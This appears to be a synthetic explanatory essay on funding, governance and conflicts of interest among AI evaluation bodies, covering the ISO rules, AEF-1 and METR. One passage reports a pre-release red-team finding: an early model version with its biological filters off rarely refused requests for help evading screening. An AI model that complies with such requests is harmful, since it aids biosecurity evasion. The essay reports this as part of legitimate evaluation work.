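# The Independence of AI Evaluation Standards Bodies: Funding, Governance and Conflicts of Interest

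## What standards bodies do and how they can lose independence

A standards body writes the criteria or methods that others use to judge a product, a system or an evaluator. In artificial intelligence (AI), international committees, industry consortia, non-profit research groups and start-up companies do this work. Their documents influence which models companies release and which products businesses buy, and some legislatures have begun to build private checks of this kind into law. Many of these bodies depend on the companies whose systems they help to judge. AI developers pay fees or make donations, lend employees to boards and committees, and decide who may examine an unreleased model. A body is independent to the extent that these ties do not change its judgements. Whether outsiders trust those judgements is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

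### Four jobs

Setting and applying a safety standard for an electric kettle involves four roles. A committee of engineers, manufacturers and consumer representatives writes the standard, which sets requirements such as how hot the handle may get and what must happen when the kettle boils dry. A laboratory, acting as the evaluator, boils a sample dry and reports the outcome. A certifier reads the report, decides whether the kettle meets the standard and issues the certificate that lets the manufacturer print a mark on the base. An accreditor inspects the laboratory and the certifier, rather than the kettle, and vouches for their competence and impartiality. The rulebook for accreditors, ISO/IEC 17011, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. According to the current version, ISO's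 *Conformity assessment* (2017), an accreditor generally derives its authority from government.

AI has at least one complete chain of this kind. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage their AI work. In January 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified it against that standard. ANAB, an American accreditor, accredits Schellman. The certificate covers Anthropic's management processes and does not assess how any model behaves.

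Organisations that test AI models often also devise the tests. METR, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, devise many of their own methods. Epoch AI, a research institute, built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) and runs models on it. Arena ranks models by users' votes. MLCommons, an industry consortium, writes benchmarks and publishes results from them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' own independence. When an organisation both writes and runs a test, outside pressure can distort the result through either the choice of what to measure or the measurement itself. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a map of the field, that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take payment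 from model developers or sell services to them.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if no tie alters the finding, and independent in appearance if a well-informed outsider who knew of the ties would see no good reason to doubt the finding. An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. A laboratory funded entirely by a manufacturer's fees may report every failure honestly and still attract suspicion. A university group that nobody suspects may be lenient towards a company that hires its graduates.

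A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could sway a judgement, whether or not it does, so we learn little about accuracy by finding one. To learn whether it changed a result, a researcher has to compare the verdict with the truth, or with the verdict of a judge who lacks the tie. Measuring its effect on trust requires asking people or watching what they buy. Capture means that a body has actually come to serve those it should be judging, which a list of donors cannot establish.

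ISO defines impartiality mostly as a matter of fact. It means the presence of objectivity, so that conflicts either do not exist or are resolved in a way that keeps them from harming the work. ISO/IEC 17065, the companion standard for certifiers, shifts towards appearance. *Conformity assessment* (2012), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, explains that the value of a certificate is the degree of confidence that an impartial and competent third party can create. That value depends on whether people believe the certificate, so an honest one can be worth little and a dishonest one can be worth a good deal, at least until the dishonesty is discovered.

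### Four channels of influence

The most familiar way for a standards body to lose independence is through its funding. Under the company-pays model, companies choose and pay their own certifier, so a certifier that fails too many clients risks losing them to a more lenient rival. Publishing who pays and how much lets outsiders discount a verdict, but it doesn't change the certifier's incentive to be lenient. Pooled funding goes further by having many companies pay into a common fund, from which a third party pays the evaluator, so that no company can threaten to withhold its evaluator's next contract. The evaluator's independence then depends on the independence of whoever manages the fund.

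Board seats and staff ties can also weaken independence, though less visibly. A company's employee may vote on criteria the company will have to meet, or an evaluator may hope to work next year for the developer being evaluated. Recusal (stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict) addresses the first problem, and a cooling-off period (a required gap between working for a company and judging it, or the reverse) addresses the second. Both safeguards depend on honest declarations, and a case from computer hardware shows how these can fail. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes how a trade association of computer makers, which had a disclosure rule, approved a design for connecting graphics hardware in 1992 after its members' representatives certified that they knew of no conflicting intellectual property. The US Federal Trade Commission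 alleged that Dell, a member, began asserting a patent against the other members once they had sold 1.4 million machines with the design. Dell settled in 1995 and agreed not to enforce the patent.

A third way a standards body can lose independence is by benefiting from the spread of its own rating. Certification fees, training courses and licences bring in income, and wide adoption brings influence even to a body that charges nothing. This gives the body a reason to set a standard that many applicants can meet, and to speak well of products that carry its mark. Green building labels such as LEED are an older example. Having a separate organisation issue the certificates removes some of the income, and outside accreditation adds a check on the certifier, but the body still has a reason to want its own standard widely adopted.

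In AI, the greatest threat to an evaluator's independence may be the developer's control of access. An outsider can buy a kettle and test it, but nobody outside the developer can examine an unreleased model, its training records or its internal safeguards without the developer's consent. An evaluator who expects to need that consent again has a reason to be lenient, even if no money changes hands. In ordinary certification, the certifier's contract obliges the client to open its records, equipment, premises and staff to examination. An evaluator who relies on the developer's permission has no such clause, and the usual safeguards do not supply one, although disclosing the access terms at least lets readers judge how much the evaluator could see. Some companies have tried embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who can see more but also depend more on the company.

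Developers can also gain access to evaluators' tests in advance. Keeping test items private is the obvious remedy, but it may have side effects. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of six model developers and found that private items narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation did not measure any real benchmark, so its results are hypotheses.

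### What the ISO rules ask for

ISO/IEC 17065 is the most developed code on these matters. IECEx, a certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, inspects certifiers using its *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), which goes through the standard clause by clause. Under the standard, a certifier must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. It must continually look for risks to its impartiality, including those from ownership, finances, shared staff, marketing and sales commissions, and be able to show how it removes or minimises each one.

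The rules on consultancy are the strictest. A certifier may not design, make, install or maintain what it certifies, and it may not offer consultancy to its clients. It may not hint that certification would go faster or cost less if the client hired a particular consultant. Staff who have advised on a product may not review it or decide on its certificate for a set period, often two years. For management system certificates, *Impartiality*, guidance from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, cites a gap of at least two years between consultancy by a related firm and certification.

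The ban covers only "consultancy" as ISO/IEC 17065 defines it, which means taking part in the design, manufacture, installation or maintenance of what is being certified. When a certifier asked in 2024 whether it could advise a client in an unrelated field, European Accreditation's *Management of CB's impartiality* (2024) confirmed that it could. The ban therefore keeps certifiers from assessing their own work, but it does little to reduce their financial dependence on clients, since losing a client who also buys unrelated advice would cost the certifier more.

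The certifier must set up a body or procedure to monitor its impartiality. The interested parties involved must be balanced so that no single interest predominates, with the certifier's own personnel counting as one interest. Those monitoring impartiality have the right to go to the authorities or the accreditor if management ignores their advice. Staff must declare past and present associations with the suppliers whose products they will handle.

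These clauses still allow the company-pays model, in which the client chooses and pays its certifier. A certifier must publish how it gets its financial support and give general information on its fees, but the required disclosures do not include the share of applicants it turns away. Most information about a client stays confidential unless the client releases it or the law requires disclosure.

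ISO/IEC 17011 sets similar rules for accreditors, who must be independent of both the certifiers they assess and those certifiers' clients. Accreditors normally do not distribute profits, and groups of them can check one another through peer evaluation. They commonly charge the bodies they accredit, so they face the same payment problem as certifiers. Neither rulebook covers the people who write standards. Some countries have separate arrangements for them. In the United States, for example, the American National Standards Institute accredits standards developers, as Chiao and colleagues mention.

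### Shopping for a lenient judge

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) presents an economic model in which a sponsor, meaning anyone with a product or idea to promote, chooses a certifier. The certifier studies the product and either endorses it, perhaps after demanding changes, or declines. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users.

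Chiao and colleagues restate the model in a few lines. A user's benefit from adopting is U = a + b + c. Here a is the strength of the product that everyone can see, b is hidden quality that only the certifier will learn, and c stands for concessions to users, such as free licences to the sponsor's patents. The sponsor's profit π falls as c rises. A certifier gives weight α to that profit, so a larger α means a friendlier certifier, and it endorses whenever

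a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0.

Users know this, so they adopt an endorsed product only if a + c, plus the average value of b among products that such a certifier would endorse, is at least zero. For any given concession, the sponsor therefore wants the most lenient certifier (the largest α) whose endorsement would still persuade users to adopt. The weaker a product's visible case, the stricter the certifier its sponsor needs and the more the sponsor must concede.

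A simpler example with invented numbers shows how much leniency belief can carry. Suppose 40 of every 100 products are good, and users adopt a certified product only if they are at least 70% confident that it is good. The certifier passes every good product and a share x of the 60 bad ones. Among certified products, the good share is then

40 / (40 + 60x).

Users adopt if this is at least 0.7. Multiplying out gives 40 ≥ 28 + 42x, so x can be at most 12/42, or about 29%. If 60 of the 100 products are good, the condition becomes 60 / (60 + 40x) ≥ 0.7, which gives x ≤ 18/28, or about 64%. In general, with a good share p and a confidence threshold t, the limit is

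x ≤ p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)), up to a ceiling of 100%.

| Good products in the field | Most bad products a believed certifier can pass | Certificates issued per 100 products at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 29 |
| 40% | 29% | 57 |
| 50% | 43% | 71 |
| 60% | 64% | 86 |
| 70% | 100% | 100 |

A field's good reputation lets its certifiers be more lenient. In the 40% case, a perfectly strict certifier would issue 40 certificates, while the most lenient one that users would still believe issues 57 and collects 17 more fees. Three in ten of the products it certifies are bad, and users are only just willing to adopt them. If a certifier mistakenly fails one good product in ten, the maximum pass rate for bad products falls from 29% to about 26%, because what users learn from a certificate depends on the ratio between the pass rates for good and bad products.

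This assumes that users can see how lenient the certifier is. If they cannot, and trust that it passes no more than 29% of bad products, the certifier could pass half of them. It would then issue 70 certificates, of which 40, or 57%, would go to good products, and users would keep adopting certified products because they believed the figure was 70%. The conflict of interest would have made certification less accurate without reducing users' trust in it. More suspicious users would reason that a certifier whose leniency nobody can observe has every incentive to pass everything. They would then learn nothing from a certificate, their confidence that a certified product was good would fall back to 40%, and they would adopt no products, not even the 40 good ones. Makers of good products therefore have their own reason to want pass rates published and verdicts rechecked.

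Reputation may restrain a certifier even when its leniency is hidden, provided that users eventually discover bad products, as they do when a kettle catches fire. Flaws in AI systems are harder to discover. Dave and colleagues treat benchmark scores as stand-ins for abilities that consumers cannot assess directly, and they compare the situation to a credence good, the economists' term for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. A rare but dangerous failure that a lenient evaluator missed might not surface for a long time.

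Chiao and colleagues (two of the three had built the original model) tested the theory by coding the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies, almost all in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. The bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and the pattern held after the researchers allowed for differences between industries. It was stronger in technical fields with many competing bodies, as one would expect if sponsors shop around, because they need more than one body to choose from. The researchers acknowledge that they found organisations by following references from one list to the next, and that the sample omits bodies that had already failed. Because the study concerns patent and licensing terms, it supports the idea that sponsors and standards bodies sort themselves by friendliness, but it does not show that the friendlier bodies endorse worse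 technology.

In theory, a seller may prefer a tough test to a lenient one. In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi (2011) model a seller who can change the price after the verdict, and who always wants either the softest test available or the toughest. The seller prefers the toughest when buyers start out sceptical and have little information of their own, which seems a lot like the market for a new kind of AI product. But the result requires a price that moves with the verdict and a test whose toughness everyone can see. Many people use AI models free or at a flat subscription price, so it is unclear how reassuring the result is.

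Lerner and Tirole doubt that regulating the choice of certifier does much good. In their model, regulation cannot improve on private choice when a standard is moderately attractive, and partial regulation makes society worse off when a standard is attractive. Their conclusion is reasonable for users who understand the certifier they are dealing with, but the case for intervention is stronger when users do not.

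### Who should make the rules

Political scientists approach the same problem by asking who takes part in setting standards. In *The Governance Triangle* (2009), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal place standard-setting schemes inside a triangle whose corners are the state, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). A company's own code of conduct belongs in the firm corner, and a label that companies and NGOs run together lies on the edge between the firm and NGO corners. Abbott and Snidal argue that a good scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity, and that no single kind of actor reliably brings all four. Firms know the technology and can put a rule into practice, but they are poor judges of themselves. NGOs can supply independence but often lack technical staff. This explains why so many schemes mix their members, and why adding a company representative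 to a board can improve a standard while compromising its independence.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied ISO, the IEC and the board that writes international accounting standards. They argued that these supposedly technical forums produce winners and losers much as politics does, and that formal openness did not make participants equal. Influence went to those who learned of a proposal early and could present a united position, which depended heavily on how well a country's domestic standards system fitted the international one. A small civil-society group with a vote on an AI standards committee may still find that the text was settled before it joined.

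Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose to keep private expertise but put a government above it. They see two gaps in AI governance: legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements, and industry standards leave value-laden choices to people whom no voter can remove. Under their scheme a government sets the outcome it wants, such as an acceptably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators and audits them against that outcome. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. (Clark works at Anthropic, which could find itself a customer in such a market.)

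Letting companies choose their regulator would bring back forum shopping, because they would have reason to pick the mildest one licensed. The government's audit would have to provide the check that sceptical users provide in Lerner and Tirole's model. Hadfield and Clark rely on that audit and on rules for competition between regulators. The audit can succeed only if officials can measure the outcome. They can measure accident rates by counting accidents, but they can't find the probability of a rare catastrophe that way.

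The pressure is probably greater in the voluntary scheme that Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers would opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several bodies to compete and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The scheme depends heavily on those safeguards, because a certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits is valuable to the developer even if no user believes it. In the example above, the 29% limit came entirely from users' disbelief. Several recent laws and bills on licensed AI verifiers now need something else to provide such a limit.

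### Borrowed legitimacy

Much AI testing is called a standard but has none of the procedures behind formal standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that using the name has political effects. Formal standards are mostly voluntary, so their acceptance depends partly on technical expertise and partly on procedure. ISO has voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and ways of handling objections, while the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, requires only "rough consensus". In other technologies, people agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs contend that in AI the evaluation comes first and replaces the agreement. They describe AI evaluations as "ad hoc releases, often created in isolation", with little concern for conflicts of interest.

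Abdu and Jacobs take their examples from governments as well as companies. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept evaluations at the centre of its work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs benchmarks, has called them both "technical tools and diplomatic levers". OpenAI presents its own evaluations as evidence of leadership on child safety, bias and elections, but Abdu and Jacobs object that skill in building a test does not make a company an expert in any of those subjects. They add that new benchmarks appear constantly and nobody agrees on which to use, so a developer can choose among them strategically, which is an easy form of forum shopping.

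Some of Abdu and Jacobs's readings are open to dispute. They quote Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI testing was far less mature than aircraft and car testing and asked for money to improve it. They take this as a case for delaying regulation, but he could equally have wanted tests that work before a law depends on them. Their argument also rests on the language of policy documents and company websites. They do not measure whether the word "standard" makes anyone trust an evaluation more, and a claim about appearance needs that sort of evidence.

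Abdu and Jacobs also see problems with formal standard-setting. Large companies have pushed for complicated standards to keep competitors out, and have shaped the research behind a standard through funding and committee seats. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making evaluations more like standards would settle the underlying political disputes. They ask policymakers to ensure that standards are agreed before tests are written, and that the public interest is represented in writing both.

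## AEF-1: evaluators write their own independence standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for evaluators' independence, on 4 December 2025, titled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce, a non-profit research group, says on its *Governance* page that the Forum is a network of third-party evaluators that it founded and chairs. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, is the chair. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the Forum as an industry group.

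In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman counted twelve member organisations. Besides Transluce, they include METR, the Center for Democracy & Technology (an advocacy group) and Guidelight, whose chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Twelve is a large share of the field, if Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI verifiers, is right. He told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of evaluation.

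The Forum's members are the evaluators whose conduct the standard covers. Professions often write their own codes, and evaluators know better than most people where a developer can apply pressure. But evaluators also have an interest in strict rules on how developers treat them and looser rules on their own duties to the public. A forum made up largely of evaluators would struggle to meet the ISO requirement for balanced interests, although that requirement applies to certifiers and not to the writers of standards.

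### What AEF-1 forbids and what it leaves to disclosure

The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work and publish. The checklist covers the conditions of the evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes two of the standard's clauses on independence, which work in quite different ways.

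Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider", the company whose AI is under evaluation, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." If the company had such control, the evaluation fails this condition, and disclosing the control does not change that.

Section 2.4 requires disclosure: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." An evaluator with a serious conflict can meet it by reporting the conflict, and the section does not require anyone to step aside. The numbered questions beneath it cover particular ties. One is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Another covers shareholdings, including any stake that a competitor of the system provider has in the evaluator. A team made up of people with second jobs at the developer could meet section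 2.4 by answering yes to the question about staff, though it might not meet section 2.2.

| Tie | Treatment under the two clauses |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator | Forbidden |
| A rival developer owns shares in the evaluator | Disclose |
| A member of the team also works for the developer or a direct rival | Disclose |
| A team member's spouse, partner or dependant owns shares directly | Disclose |
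| A team member has recently left the developer, or is discussing a job there | No specific question |
| A team member's brother or sister owns shares | No specific question |
| The evaluator's donor owns shares in the developer | No specific question |

On resources, AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The word "often" makes this guidance rather than a requirement, so an evaluator who gets less time can still use the checklist and report the shortfall.

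The AI Evaluator Forum set stricter conditions on payment and editorial control in a later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, AI companies may not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of terms worth codifying and concedes that "far more work will be necessary".

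*Audit Cards* (2025), a predecessor of AEF-1, surveyed 28 earlier works on AI evaluation and drew up a reporting template from them. The template covers who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered and how it worked, what access and resources the auditor had, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it. Developers could add this information to the reports they already publish with a new model. The template has no equivalent of AEF-1's section 2.2 because it describes an evaluation without setting a condition that the evaluation can fail.

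### What the first users disclosed

The Forum's letter lists three early adopters of the standard: Transluce, for an evaluation of how models behave towards people with mental health problems; METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026; and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities. All three adopted it voluntarily.

SecureBio's disclosure is the clearest example of the checklist being useful. According to the disclosure, as reported by NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received four days. The disclosure listed these figures beside the standard's 20 days. Readers can see that SecureBio had a fifth of the time a full evaluation often takes and give a reassuring result less weight, whereas without the form the findings would have looked like those of any other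 pre-release test.

Testing of the next model went somewhat better. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a timetable of 15 weekdays, from first access on 26 October to the final report on 13 November. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates only on 6 November, which left six weekdays, including that day, to examine something close to the released product. SecureBio found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The longer window allowed time for a retest. The earlier disclosure of a four-day window may or may not have contributed to the extra time, though such publicity gives a developer some reason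 to offer more.

Disclosure does less for editorial control. An evaluator can apparently control its conclusions without controlling how much of the evidence the public sees. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, based on internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had complete independence in its conclusions. In the same post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

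### Bak-Coleman's objections

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which he critiqued in a second post on 3 December 2026. He complains that almost all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, that about a third are self-citations, and that it omits the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. He notes that the equivalent policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about a page.

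Bak-Coleman makes his case with a parable. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity equal to what he gave up. The brother also worries that a poor report would end his chances of being invited back. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. As Bak-Coleman reads the AEF-1 checklist, no specific question on it would catch any of these conflicts.

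The general duty in section 2.4 covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and it is hard to see how a job offer from the company under evaluation could be irrelevant. A brother who kept quiet about one would be breaching the standard. But a general duty lets the conflicted person decide what is relevant. A specific question removes that discretion, because a person with a job offer who is asked about job offers must either disclose it or lie.

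METR's record shows that the general duty works unevenly. During the Anthropic assessment, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR did disclose the job talks publicly, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. A contributor to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI, and the AEF-1 checklist does not mention this. Bak-Coleman's third example is a co-author of Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. The co-author had earlier consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's own report on that model.

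His most persuasive proposal is a look-back period for past employment. The journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper, but this rule does not stop them from publishing. A similar question in AEF-1 would add one line to the checklist and would have revealed the OpenAI ties at both METR and Transluce. It would not cover talks about future jobs, which would need a separate question.

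The text also supports the objection about competitors. Section 2.2 forbids control by the system provider but does not mention its rivals. OpenAI could therefore control Anthropic's evaluator, and Anthropic could control OpenAI's, without breaching that clause. A rival's evaluator might be too harsh, but two companies that each controlled the other's evaluator could also settle into mutual leniency. The question about shareholdings would reveal a rival's stake but not control gained through a large contract.

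For comparison, Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology's rules for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A tie to a company counts as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one the guideline addresses. Panellists with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

His example from AI is Goodfire, an interpretability company (it studies the internal workings of models). Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Ownership ties between one developer and another's assessor therefore already occur, but this case does not show that a rival has used the gap in section 2.2. If Anthropic still holds its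 stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

AEF-1's specific wording on family ties covers direct shareholdings of a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant, but in Bak-Coleman's parable a sister holds the shares and a father made the original investment. The general duty has worked better here than the parable suggests. METR has volunteered that some people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with AI company staff, as NPR reported, and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI developers. A less candid evaluator could leave all of this out on the grounds that the questions don't cover it.

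A checklist can do least about future access. METR has stated that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. Disclosing that incentive does not remove it. AEF-1 binds evaluators, so it cannot oblige a developer to invite one back after a damning report. The medical rules offer little help, because look-back periods and voting bars address ties a person already has, while the concern here is whether the company will continue the relationship. Addressing it would require binding the developer, for example through a law or a contract covering several future models.

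The last objection concerns donors who own stakes in AI companies, as Bak-Coleman believes several of the Forum members' backers do. An evaluator can name its donors but may not know what they own, so any rule requiring disclosure of their holdings would have to start with the donors. A workable rule might require an evaluator to ask its largest donors about their holdings and publish the answers, including any refusals.

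Bak-Coleman documents ties but does not show, or claim to show, that any of them changed a finding. His conclusion is about legitimacy, or what the first section called independence in appearance. He uses the test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who saw the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He then asks readers to imagine evaluators of oil companies with similar funding. The comparison is effective, but it is a thought experiment. METR's test has a similar weakness, because METR's staff have to guess what the outsider would think. Nobody in this dispute has shown AEF-1 disclosures to members of the public and measured the effect on their trust.

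### The case for a low minimum

A defender of AEF-1 can point out that evaluators have little leverage over developers. They often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. No law required outside evaluations when NPR reported in September 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended them. An evaluator that insisted on strict conditions might lose the work to one that did not, or the developer might skip outside evaluation.

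Expertise is scarce as well. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, says that people who know enough to evaluate these systems will probably have had contact with the companies at some point. A ban on everyone with past ties to the companies could leave an evaluator with nobody able to do the job.

This argument is strong against some of the stricter rules and weak against others. Suppose four members of a ten-person team have worked for the developer within the past four years. A journal-style rule would add four lines to the report and keep all ten at work. Under a rule like the cardiologists', all ten could run tests and debate the results, but only the six without ties could settle the conclusions. Only a four-year ban would shrink the team, by 40%. By comparison, a developer that grants four days instead of 20 cuts the team's working time by 80%. Small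 evaluators can answer more questions about themselves, and most could probably follow the cardiologists' rule too. A tiny group whose members all have ties could not, and might need to bring in an outsider to sign off its conclusions.

A common minimum could also strengthen evaluators against developers. If all the evaluators with the relevant skills refused to work below certain terms, a developer could not shop around for a more lenient one. AEF-1 does not yet work like this for time. SecureBio accepted four days, reduced its scope and said so, which was honest and probably more useful than refusing. But this means the 20-day figure serves as a warning to readers, and the developer can disregard it with little consequence beyond some embarrassment.

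### Stricter rules for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), published a month after AEF-1, proposed a much more demanding regime. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and its practices as a company. The contributors came from more than two dozen organisations and included Stosz and several METR staff, although being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. People close to AEF-1 were therefore thinking about stricter safeguards when it was new, which suggests that the Forum settled for what evaluators could do at once.

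Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory, whereas AEF-1 binds only those who choose to adopt it. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. In METR's two cases, these would have kept the former OpenAI employee away from the evaluation of OpenAI for a time and delayed the other evaluator's move to Anthropic. Delaying moves to developers is more valuable, because a job that an evaluator cannot take for a year or two is a weaker inducement to leniency. It is also harder to impose, because an evaluation organisation has little power over someone who has resigned. The developer would have to agree not to hire that person during the cooling-off period, or a regulator would have to enforce it.

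Their proposal for standard terms of engagement aims to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Auditors would set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming an approach the company had picked. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft without gaining undue influence over its conclusions. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version. That last provision would have allowed much of what Anthropic did to METR's report, but someone outside the company could have read the original.

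The proposal also grades how much an audit can establish, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Such a grade would add to a conflict checklist, because an evaluator with no ties to the developer may still have seen only what the developer chose to show.

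AEF-1 and the proposal by Brundage and colleagues differ most in enforcement. AEF-1 relies on evaluators' own answers about themselves, and Bak-Coleman found the gaps in METR's answers by comparing them with staff members' public histories. Brundage and colleagues would give the job of checking auditors to a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Such accreditation would be a heavy burden for a group the size of SecureBio. They suggest tiers of certification, specialist endorsements and joint bids by several small organisations, so that an auditor would not need every kind of expertise itself.

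## METR and embedded evaluators: donated money and company-granted access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) accepts no money from AI companies, which makes it a useful test of how much independence an evaluator gains by refusing the company's fee. It still depends on donors, who pay its staff, and on developers, who decide what those staff may examine. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022, and it grew out of the evaluation work of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

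### Who pays METR

METR had revenue of $13.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, which is compiled from METR's tax filing. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists the same revenue under 2025 and adds that no single source supplied half or more of it. METR received a large early grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort with the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

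By September 2026 METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, more than five times its 2024 revenue. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles this to an annual rate of $142 million, but that figure is probably misleading because donors often pay a commitment over several years.

METR's website lists many of its donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some money arrives through pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, so the list does not show who originally gave it. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

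METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes had previously written on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR would accept gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The new rule removes the most obvious problem, but it refers to employees, so someone who has left a company and kept its shares could presumably still donate.

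The companies do provide free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the tokens as given in exchange for help with testing models, which makes them sound more like payment in kind than a gift. How much leverage they give a company depends on what it would cost METR to replace them. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy a good deal of ordinary model use at list price, though it could not buy access to an unreleased model. Publishing the yearly value of the tokens would show whether METR could afford to replace the ordinary use.

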